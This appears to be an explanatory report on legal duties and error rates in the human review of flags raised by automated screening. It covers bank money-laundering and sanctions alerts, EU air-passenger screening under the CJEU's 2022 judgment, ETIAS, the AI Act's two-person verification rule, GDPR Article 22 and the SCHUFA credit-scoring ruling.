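# Human review of flags raised by automated screening: legal duties, error rates and evidence

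## What is an automated flag, and what does it mean for a person to review it?

An automated flag is a mark that screening software puts on a case because the case may be high risk. The software checks every case in a large population and picks out a few for attention. Banks screen payments this way, border agencies screen travellers, welfare offices screen benefit claims, police forces screen faces and online platforms screen posts. Some fields call a flag a hit, an alert or a positive match.

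Human review is a person's check of one flag before the flag has consequences. EU law on air passengers calls it individual review "by non-automated means". If the reviewer confirms the flag, an authority or company can act on it. If the reviewer rejects it, the matter normally ends there. Regulators also use the wider term "human oversight", which EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.)

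### From data to action

Suppose a schoolteacher in Ohio inherits $200,000 from an uncle abroad and receives the money in her bank account by wire transfer. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from FFIEC, a joint council of American bank regulators, sets out what happens next. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

The bank's monitoring system takes in deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions directly from the bank's central records. A simple system checks them against fixed rules, such as a daily limit on cash deposits, which may be stricter for some groups of customers. An adaptive system compares a customer's activity with her own history or with that of similar customers. The teacher's account normally shows a salary and household bills, so a credit of $200,000 is far outside its profile.

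The system also needs a threshold, the level above which it flags a case. The bank sets this level and can choose badly. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only customers who handle more than $10,000 in cash in a day. American banks must report cash transactions above that amount, so people who want to avoid a report commonly stay slightly below it, and the filter misses them.

The teacher's transfer passes the threshold and the system raises a flag. At this point the bank knows only that the transaction is unusual. FFIEC lists inheritances, gifts and property sales among the legitimate events that can set off an alert. For the same reason, the legal deadline for reporting, 30 days if the bank can identify a suspect, starts when someone at the bank has reviewed the payment and concluded that it is suspicious, not when the software flags it.

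An investigator on the bank's staff reviews the account and what the bank knows about the customer, searches public sources if necessary, and writes down a conclusion. A single decision maker or a committee then either files a suspicious activity report with the government or records why the bank is not filing one. The bank does not have to establish that anyone committed a crime, since that is law enforcement's job. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and advises examiners to focus on the bank's process rather than individual decisions.

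### Matching a list and scoring a pattern

The transfer also goes through a different kind of screening, in which banks compare the names in a payment with lists of people and companies under sanctions. The uncle may share most of his name with someone on the American list. List matching of this kind goes wrong through mistaken identity, when the software links a record to the wrong person. The error in scoring against a pattern or model is mistaken inference, because the bank has the right customer and the right amount but draws a false conclusion from them.

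List matching also uses a score and a threshold, because names vary in spelling and software has to allow for near matches. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, has a public search page called the *Sanctions List Search Tool*. It rates how similar each name on the list is to the name the user enters. A score of 100 means an exact match, and a lower threshold returns more names. The calculation combines Jaro-Winkler, which compares the characters in two strings, with Soundex, which codes names by sound, so that Smith and Smyth receive the same code.

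Many of the matches are false positives, as OFAC acknowledges in guidance updated in September 2026. OFAC recommends that the reviewer first establish which list produced the hit, then compare the whole entry with what the company knows about its customer: full name, date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and address. A matching address proves little, since several businesses can share one. If the birth date and nationality differ, the reviewer can usually clear the payment. If several details agree and nothing rules the match out, the company checks whether a licence or exemption covers the payment. If neither does, the company freezes the money or refuses the transaction, depending on the sanctions, and reports this to OFAC within ten business days.

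The company makes the final judgement. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) advised banks to discuss a payment with the office before blocking it on less than an exact match. In the 2026 guidance, OFAC declines to confirm either matches or false positives.

A reviewer can compare only the details that the list contains, and older entries sometimes lack a birth date or an identity number. The U.S. Treasury noted this in *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* in July 2026, when it added identifying information to 22 entries and removed 84 people and entities. Some of the people it removed had died, and others no longer mattered to American policy. Comparing birth dates does not reveal that an entry is out of date, because the match is still correct.

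A birth date doesn't help the teacher with the other flag, the one for unusual activity. To clear it, the reviewer needs evidence of an innocent explanation, such as a copy of the will, which the bank may not have on file. This is harder when the score comes from a complex statistical model, because the reviewer may not be able to tell what produced the flag. The EDPS warns that this makes it difficult for reviewers to question a result. Many agencies use both methods. European governments, for instance, compare air passengers' booking data with databases and with pre-determined criteria. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2022) requires a person to check the hits from either.

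### Measuring the errors

A false positive is a flag on an innocent case. A false negative, or miss, is a real case that the system does not flag. The other common measures are calculated from the numbers of these two errors and of correct results. In the invented example below, a bank screens 1,000 payments, of which 20 are money laundering.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
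| Money laundering | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are real: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
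- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent payments that are flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the bank flags 49 of 980 innocent payments, a false positive rate of 5%. Those 49 payments make up about 75% of its 65 flags. The gap between the two percentages widens as real cases become rarer.

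Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide. Here the system gets 947 payments right, so its accuracy is 94.7%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98% and catch nobody. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, makes the same point about e-mail in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of incoming messages are spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless. The ICO recommends precision and recall instead.

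Improving one of those measures usually worsens the other. If the bank lowers its threshold, it will catch more of the 20 real cases but also flag more innocent customers. Which error matters more depends on the setting. The EDPS contrasts a bank that wrongly treats a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys and inconveniences the customer, with a hospital that fails to detect a breast cancer. The effect on the individual also depends on what a flag leads to. In the ICO's example of software that picks out job applicants for interview, a false positive wastes the employer's time, while a false negative means a qualified person loses the chance of a job.

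A real bank would not know which 20 payments in the table are money laundering. It would know how many payments the system flagged and how many of those flags its reviewers rejected, so it could calculate the overturn rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers reject. This equals the share of wrong flags only if the reviewers make no mistakes or their mistakes cancel out. In some fields there may be no correct answer to compare with. The ICO gives the example of judging whether a social media post is offensive, where a high accuracy figure may show only that the software agrees with the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data.

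### Two meanings of "margin of error"

Judges and statisticians use "margin of error" to mean different things. In 2022 the CJEU held that automated analyses of passenger data "necessarily present some margin of error" because they rely on unverified data and on models and criteria fixed in advance. It had used almost the same words in 2020 about the automated analysis of telephone and internet records. In both judgments the court used the phrase to mean that some flags will be wrong, and it set no numerical limit.

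A margin of error is the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from using a sample. Suppose an auditor checks the precision of a system that has raised many thousands of flags by drawing 100 of them at random, and finds that 25 are right. The estimated precision is 25%, with a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 flags and the same percentage, the margin falls to about 2.7 points. This is one reason the ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, part of an audit toolkit, asks organisations to record the method and size of the samples their human testers will use.

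If an auditor checked every flag without mistakes, the statistical margin of error would be zero, but the margin of error in the court's sense would be as large as before because three-quarters of the flags would still be wrong.

### Review, appeal and supervision

In human review, a person checks each flag individually before it has consequences. The EDPS believes oversight can matter most at this stage, because the reviewer can still intervene.

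An appeal comes after the decision, and the affected person has to start it, so they must know about the decision and understand enough of it to challenge it. In passenger screening, the CJEU requires the authorities to ensure that passengers can understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court. The court that hears the challenge must be able to examine the grounds and the evidence.

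Some flags cannot be appealed. US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her, and it protects the bank from civil liability for filing, as FFIEC explains. If the bank wrongly reports the teacher, she will probably never find out. Only the bank's own reviewer can clear her before the report reaches the government.

Supervision covers the whole system. Data protection officers, auditors and regulators examine the criteria, the databases, the error rates and the reviewers' work. They may do this before or while an organisation uses the system, often by checking a sample of past decisions. Sampling takes less work than reviewing every case, but the EDPS points out that it happens after the decisions are made, when the harm may already have happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no individual check.

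Supervision can, however, find misses, which review of flags cannot. The reviewers in the bank example receive 65 payments and never see the other 935, which include four cases of money laundering. Suppose they reject 45 of the 49 false positives but also wrongly reject one of the 16 real cases. The bank then acts on 19 payments, of which 15 are real cases, so precision rises from about 25% to 79%. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, because the bank now misses five real cases instead of four. However good the reviewers are, checking only flagged payments can only leave the number of misses unchanged or increase it. To find the original four, somebody has to open payments that the system did not flag, and a random search would find roughly one miss in every 230 of them.

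A reviewer's mistake can also have effects after the case is closed. Some companies keep what OFAC calls a "false hit list" of customers whom reviewers have cleared, and the software stops raising alerts about them. This spares innocent people repeated delays, but if a reviewer clears the wrong person, that person's later payments may go through without any check.

This example assumes that the reviewers remove most of the errors, but the EDPS cautions that adding a person to a process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Human review therefore raises the questions of why the law requires it, how to measure the errors it is supposed to correct, and whether reviewers actually correct them.

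## Why does EU law require a person to check every hit on air passengers?

EU law requires the check because the Court of Justice of the EU regards wrong hits as unavoidable in this kind of screening. The court upheld the screening of air passengers partly on the understanding that a person would find and remove the wrong hits. It developed this argument in three rulings between 2017 and 2022.

### The directive

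The duty to have a person check every hit comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive. Passenger name records (PNR) contain the details of a booking: names, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage and the other people on the same reservation. Airlines send them to a passenger information unit in each country, a police or similar authority or a branch of one, 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when boarding has finished. The unit's software compares every passenger's data with databases or pre-determined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

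Three provisions put a person between the software and the passenger:

- Under Article 6(5), someone must individually review any positive match "by non-automated means" to verify whether the police or another competent authority needs to act.
- Under Article 6(6), the unit may send the results of automated processing to those authorities only case by case and only after this review.
- Under Article 7(6), the authorities may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a passenger, or significantly affects them, "only by reason of the automated processing of PNR data".

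The first two provisions bind the passenger information unit, and the third binds the police, customs or other authority that receives the hit. None of them specifies how to carry out the review or what counts as a good reason to reject a hit. The court later provided some of this guidance.

### The rulings of 2017 and 2020

The European Parliament asked the CJEU whether a draft agreement to send PNR data to Canada was compatible with EU law. In Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, the court observed that Canada would use pre-set models and criteria to analyse unverified data. It concluded that some of the results were bound to be wrong, which the French government and the European Commission conceded at the hearing (paragraph 169). Referring to a 2008 EDPS opinion, the court found that the margin of error appeared to be significant (paragraph 170), but it cited no measurement of the error.

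Article 15 of the draft agreement barred Canada from taking decisions that significantly harmed a passenger "solely on the basis of automated processing". The court derived a duty from this prohibition. Because some results will be wrong, a person must individually re-examine every positive result before Canada takes any measure against the passenger (paragraph 173).

As well as re-examination, the court wanted criteria specific and reliable enough to pick out people who might be under "reasonable suspicion", and databases that were reliable and up to date (paragraph 172). It also wanted the EU and Canada to examine the reliability of the criteria and databases in their joint reviews, using statistics and international research (paragraph 174). The court accepted that Canada could receive data on all passengers, but the agreement could not go ahead as drafted because the court objected to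 other parts of it. According to the CJEU press release, these included the rules on sensitive data, which cover matters such as religion and health.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about French surveillance law, the CJEU considered automated analysis of the telephone and internet records of a whole population. The court allowed this only for a strictly limited period, while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable (paragraphs 177 and 178). A court or an independent body must also be able to review the decision to start the analysis, and its ruling must be binding (paragraph 179).

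In paragraph 182, the court applies the Canadian reasoning to individual hits. A person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities take a measure against someone, such as collecting their data in real time. This time the court had no clause like Article 15 of the Canadian agreement to interpret, and it inferred the duty from the margin of error and its own earlier opinion. This suggests that the duty would exist under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights even if the PNR Directive did not mention it.

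### The 2022 judgment

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's PNR law in the country's Constitutional Court, which referred questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2019. The CJEU answered in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), known as *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). It found that the directive seriously interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection because it sets up continuous, untargeted surveillance of everyone who flies (paragraph 111). Under the Charter, such an interference is lawful only if it is appropriate, meaning that it helps achieve a legitimate aim, and strictly necessary.

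In paragraph 106, the court began its argument about errors by repeating that some hits are bound to be wrong, this time with statistics. According to the European Commission, review showed that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of six of the people it identified in 2018 and 2019. The court added that a hit leads to a careful analysis of the person's data. Review therefore burdens innocent passengers too, since an official studies their booking before clearing them.

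In paragraph 123, the CJEU considered whether a system that makes so many errors is appropriate. It held that false positives and misses can limit the system's appropriateness but do not make it inappropriate. The system only has to contribute to the fight against terrorism and serious crime, and the Commission had reported that the system had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. Almost any screening that sometimes succeeds could meet this low standard.

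The court then says in paragraph 124 that, given the number of false positives, whether the system is appropriate "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the check that people carry out afterwards. If reviewers in a country confirmed nearly everything the software flagged, this part of the justification would no longer hold there, although the court did not say what should happen in that case.

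The argument does not cover misses, which reviewers cannot find by checking hits. The court mentioned that misses were possible but did not estimate their number, and its only response was that the system does find some people.

The reliance on human review also limits which software can be used. The court held in paragraph 194 that the word "pre-determined" in the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the reviewer has nothing to test. The court warned in paragraph 195 that such programs could make individual review redundant and could deprive passengers of an effective remedy, because they could not show that a result was discriminatory.

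It is not clear how far this ban extends. A model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged does not modify its own criteria, so it may fall outside paragraph 194. The concern about opacity in paragraph 195 would still apply to it if its hits were impossible to explain. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) welcomes this part of the judgment and draws the wider principle from it: review is effective only if the reviewer can understand why the program arrived at a match. (EDRi is a European network of digital rights organisations.)

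The court also told countries to produce fewer wrong hits in the first place. Passenger information units must regularly review their criteria and use their experience of applying them to reduce false positives "as much as possible" (paragraph 201). The criteria must take into account facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt (paragraph 200). Units may use only databases on persons or objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert (paragraph 188). The directive's text would have allowed any "relevant" database, and the court feared that officials might use booking data to search intelligence files and build profiles of people simply because they planned to fly (paragraph 184).

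### What the reviewer has to do

Suppose the software flags a woman who has checked in four suitcases for a two-day trip and booked through a travel agency that traffickers have used. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a University of Groningen analysis, gives suspect agencies and baggage that doesn't match the itinerary as examples of what the criteria can include. The reviewer opens the booking and sees that she is one of 30 people on the same reservation, most with similar baggage. They may well be a sports team or a group travelling to a trade fair.

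Article 6(5) requires the reviewer to verify only whether an authority needs to act, but the CJEU set a stricter test. The unit must not pass on a hit if the review finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime (paragraph 204). An unusual amount of luggage is unlikely to be enough. The suspected offence, however serious, must also have an objective link with air travel, even if only an indirect one (paragraph 157). Drug smuggling on a flight has a direct link, and using a flight to escape prosecution has an indirect one.

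The reviewer must also check for discrimination. The directive forbids criteria based on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and several other characteristics. The court extended the ban to criteria that seem neutral but put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage (paragraph 197). If the unit has reason to believe that the processing leads to discriminatory results, it must not pass those results on (paragraph 204). The same duties apply to hits from a database.

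Each country must ensure that its unit has clear, precise and objective criteria for the review (paragraph 206), so that different officials treat similar cases in the same way (paragraph 205). The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful (paragraph 207). It must also have the staff and equipment to do this work (paragraph 180).

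If the reviewer in the example finds grounds for suspicion, the hit goes to the police or customs, who must take the result of the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated result (paragraph 208). This rule probably matters most when the reviewer confirms only part of a hit, for instance by rejecting one of the two grounds for it, because the police should never receive a hit that the reviewer rejects altogether. The police must also ensure that both the automated processing and the review were lawful (paragraph 209). The passenger's right to understand how the software's criteria work also covers the review criteria, though the authorities need not disclose either set of criteria during the administrative procedure (paragraph 210).

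The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities work together, wants the standard of reasonable suspicion to apply even before the software runs. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) advises that the facts and evidence on which a unit targets travellers must already be able to give rise to such a suspicion. The later human review is then an additional safeguard.

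The judgment also affects how long a unit can keep a record of a rejected hit. Article 12(5) of the directive lets the unit store the rejection so that the same false match does not come up again, as banks do with customers they have cleared. It may keep this record only while it has the underlying booking data. The directive set that period at five years, but the EDPB explains that, under the judgment, countries may not keep every passenger's data beyond six months. This limit protects passengers in other ways, but a traveller who shares a name with a wanted person may be wrongly flagged again once the record is deleted.

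### No limit on the error rate

EDRi argues that the court should have struck the system down because an analysis that wrongly identifies five out of six people it flags is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime, and so fails the test of necessity. It also criticises the court for setting no standard of precision. If "some margin of error" can mean that more than 80% of hits are wrong, countries may use analysis of any quality as long as somebody reviews the results.

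EDRi is right that the judgment sets no limit on the share of hits that may be wrong. The reasoning in paragraphs 123 and 124 would be the same if 99 hits in 100 were wrong, and *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* cites even worse figures from Germany and Austria. A reviewer has to reject five wrong hits for every right one when one hit in six is right, but 999 when only one in a thousand is, which makes it much harder to believe that the check will work properly. The court relied entirely on this check without considering how many wrong hits would overwhelm the reviewers.

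The other half of EDRi's argument is weaker. Real cases are rare among passengers, so a high share of wrong hits does not in itself prove that screening is useless. Even if five out of six hits are wrong, the sixth may be someone the police would otherwise have missed. Whether this justifies the intrusion depends on how many such people the screening finds, how much wrong hits harm everyone else, and whether a less intrusive measure would work as well.

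The evidence on the last of these points is thin. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) reported that national authorities had achieved tangible results, but the claim that these would have been impossible without PNR data came from the authorities themselves, who use the system.

The court partly answered this objection. It treated the error rate mainly as a question of appropriateness, which requires only that a measure contribute to its aim. But it returned to the error rate when considering necessity, and said in paragraph 201 that reducing false positives helps keep the use of the criteria within what is strictly necessary. A unit that knows most of its hits are wrong and never revises its criteria would therefore be breaking the law. Units must keep improving their criteria, though they have no fixed target to meet.

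Paragraph 198 might come closer to setting a limit, because there the CJEU required criteria to target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. If reviewers reject nearly all the hits from one rule because they find no reasonable suspicion, a passenger could argue that the rule does not target such people and is unlawful. The court did not draw this conclusion or give a probability at which suspicion becomes reasonable. The argument would also work only for hits from criteria. A wrong database hit may be a case of mistaken identity, which is little evidence of whether the police had good reason to look for the person on the list.

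### Bias in the review

The court's reasoning assumes that reviewers correct the software's mistakes. EDRi objects that the court ignored confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the pressure on police officers to intervene when a system flags someone as a risk. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* makes a similar criticism about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also describes how officials may accept or reject hits according to their own prejudices. Human review could then make the results more discriminatory than the software's output.

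Several of the CJEU's requirements are relevant to these risks, although the court did not discuss the risks by name. Written criteria and a uniform practice leave less room for an official's personal views. Documentation lets the data protection officer or the national supervisory authority look for patterns in the decisions. The police must ensure that the review was lawful, and a passenger can challenge the criteria behind it.

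According to the Groningen analysis, this is probably not enough. The court gave no guidance on what the review criteria should contain, so each country has to write its own. The police can probably check only whether the reviewer followed the unit's procedure, which would not reveal bias in the procedure itself. Reviewing so many false positives also adds considerably to the units' workload, which makes mistakes more likely.

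Discrimination is also difficult to detect without comparing many hits. A rule about a certain route or travel agency may seem reasonable in each case and still flag members of one ethnic group far more often than others. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* notes that names, addresses and travel dates can stand in for ethnicity or religion, and that units cannot remove them without making the data useless. *The grand gala of PNR litigations*, a case note on the judgment, warns that automated processing turns assumptions about personal characteristics and risk into code, which may compound discrimination.

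The ban on sensitive data makes the comparison even harder. National authorities told the European Commission that their systems filter out such data, and that criteria based on ethnicity or religion are therefore impossible. This prevents direct discrimination, but it also leaves a unit without records of passengers' ethnicity or religion that it could use to test whether its rules discriminate indirectly. An individual reviewer can therefore rarely fulfil the duty to exclude discriminatory results. A supervisory authority with access to the rules and a large sample of hits would have a better chance.

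Another weakness is that a seconded police officer may review hits for the officer's own force. The European Parliament and Council made the passenger information unit part of law enforcement and allowed the authorities that receive its hits to second staff to it. The court was much stricter about police requests to the unit for information about particular passengers after a flight. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body that has no part in the investigation must approve such a request first (paragraphs 223 and 226).

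The court did not extend this requirement of independence to the review of hits. This makes practical sense, since a judge could hardly examine every hit in the day or two before a flight. But a passenger whom the software flags gets a less independent check than one whose data the police request later, even though nobody may have suspected the flagged passenger before the software ran.

### Compliance

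The CJEU left the directive in force and interpreted it so that it would comply with the Charter (paragraph 228). Critics found this odd. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* observes that the court curtailed almost all of the directive's central tenets yet upheld an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance. EDRi considers some of the court's interpretations contrary to the directive's wording. The text of Article 6(5) has not changed, so an official who reads only that text will not find the requirements of reasonable suspicion, written review criteria or a check for discrimination. Countries have to put these into their own laws and procedures.

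The European Commission found in 2020, before the judgment, that all the member states it reviewed had already written the human check into national law. They enforced it through the design of their computer systems and the internal procedures of their units. However, four countries had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria, and five had left out the duty of the police and other authorities to avoid discrimination in their decisions. These findings concern what the law provided for and do not show how carefully anyone reviewed a hit.

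In a March 2025 statement, the EDPB said that some countries had begun to adapt to the judgment but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts throughout the Member States". It urged Member States to change their practice and their laws, and national supervisory authorities reserved the right to act against those that did not comply. The finding covers the whole judgment, including its limits on data retention and on flights within the EU. The EDPB did not report how many units had adopted written criteria for reviewing hits, so it is unclear how widely that duty is being met.

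Some of the resistance concerned other parts of the ruling. After the judgment, the presidency of the Council of the EU wrote a discussion paper for governments that referred to "strong operational reasons" for continuing to screen flights within the EU. EU legislators have since adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/13, on the passenger data that airlines collect at check-in. The EDPB notes that the regulation's criteria for selecting such flights are in line with the judgment. When the Board reissued its statement in July 2026, it made an editorial change to one footnote and left its 2025 assessment of the member states unchanged.

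## Which other laws require human review, and what counts as a real review?

The laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty to review, and fewer people get a review when the trigger comes later. Some laws require a person to check every flag, as with air passengers. Others require review only when an organisation makes a decision that seriously affects someone, and a few only after someone complains.

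| Rule | What triggers it | What has to happen | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU travel authorisation (ETIAS), Articles 22 and 26 | A hit on an application | Staff check the match, then assess the risk | Adopted in 2018, system not operating |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | A remote biometric identification | Two people separately confirm it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| US Computer Matching Act | A data match that could cost someone a federal benefit | The agency confirms the information independently | In force |
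| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person takes a real part, or intervenes on request | In force |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A police decision with adverse legal or significant effects | A person takes a real part, or intervenes on request | In force through national laws |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) | Accepting, refusing or dropping a customer | A person intervenes meaningfully | Applies from 10 July 2027 |
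| Canada's directive on automated decisions | A federal decision with high impact | A person makes the final decision | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person intervenes on request | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | The business offers an opt-out or, in some cases, a human appeal | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
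| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | A user's complaint | Qualified staff supervise the answer | In force |

### Duties to check each flag

ETIAS is the EU's planned travel permit for visitors who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), software will compare each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system will issue the permit without human review.

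A hit normally goes first to a central unit, which has 12 hours to check whether the applicant's details match the record or indicator that triggered it. If they don't match and there is no other hit, the unit deletes the false hit and the system issues the permit. If they do match, or the staff are still unsure who the applicant is, the file goes to a national unit in a member state for a decision.

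The central unit can catch mistaken identity, for instance when a traveller shares a name and birth date with someone on the watchlist. When a harmless applicant fits a risk indicator perfectly, however, only the national unit can correct the mistaken inference that the applicant poses a risk. The national unit must assess the risk individually and may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator.

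For some other hits, Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 requires the national unit to refuse the permit. It must do so if the Schengen Information System, the EU's shared database of police and border alerts, lists the applicant's passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or contains an alert refusing the applicant entry. If the passport appears only in Interpol's database of lost and stolen documents, the official assesses the risk and decides. "Manual processing" can therefore mean either making a real judgement or confirming an outcome that the law has already fixed.

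The staff member who assesses the risk must record the result and the justification in the application file. The system adds the date and time, the staff member's name and the data linked to the hit.

None of this has started, so there are no figures yet on how many hits the officials reject. Most of the regulation applies only from a date that the European Commission has yet to choose (immigrazione.it, 2025). In August 2026, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported an indefinite delay, and in October *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) found that a launch before the end of the year was unlikely. The EU promises to announce the date several months in advance (Which?, *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*).

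The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026).

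If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. The second check helps much less if the same blurred photograph misleads both reviewers. Requiring two confirmations also increases misses. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of the true matches, the pair will miss almost 10% of them. Recital 73 of the Act makes the two-person rule easier to satisfy, since one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

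The rule has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry in these uses. The exception reduces the minimum from two people to one, because the police still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output. Article 5(3) sets this limit for live identification, and Article 26(10) sets it for searches of recorded images.

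Most other high-risk systems have no such rule for each output. Under the rest of Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its results and stop it. The European Commission gives the example of software, made up of several modules, that flags travellers as possible irregular migrants and sends them to secondary screening. It classes the whole system as high-risk, even though no module would be high-risk on its own. A border agency using it would need trained overseers, but Article 14 would not entitle each flagged traveller to an individual check.

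Most of these high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Other systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

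### Duties that depend on a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. People do not have to invoke the right, because the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

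An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender can comply by involving a loan officer in every decision, or by relying on one of these exceptions and providing an officer for applicants who ask for one.

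Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 allows a fully automated decision with adverse legal effects or other significant effects only if a law authorises it and provides at least a right to human intervention. There is no exception for contract or consent.

These rules apply only where there is a decision, so many flags fall outside them. If software picks out a traveller for a ten-minute bag search, lawyers could argue about whether this affects the traveller "significantly". The question doesn't arise under the rule for air passengers, because the unit must review every hit before passing it on, whatever the police might do with it.

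From 10 July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow banks and other regulated businesses to use software to decide whether to take on, refuse or drop a customer, carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or change how closely they check someone. The regulation requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of each such decision. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

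The list does not include reporting a customer to the authorities, and the right to an explanation does not cover such reports. If the Ohio schoolteacher with the inheritance banked in Europe, this clause would protect her better against losing her account than against a mistaken report. The bank would still need grounds for suspicion under the regulation's other rules to report her, but the clause would not guarantee human intervention, even though a report is what she would be least able to object to.

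The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. These changes were still being negotiated when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### When a score is itself the decision

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* (C-634/21).

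SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, the agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

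OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who refused to act, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked.

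The CJEU agreed. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation. As quoted by Mondaq, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The agency then needs one of Article 22's three exceptions, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

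Regulators and courts have since applied the ruling to other companies. In September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen, the Austrian data protection authority examined a case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's application online and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority found that no person had taken part in the rejection and that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 had been decisive. It barred KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent.

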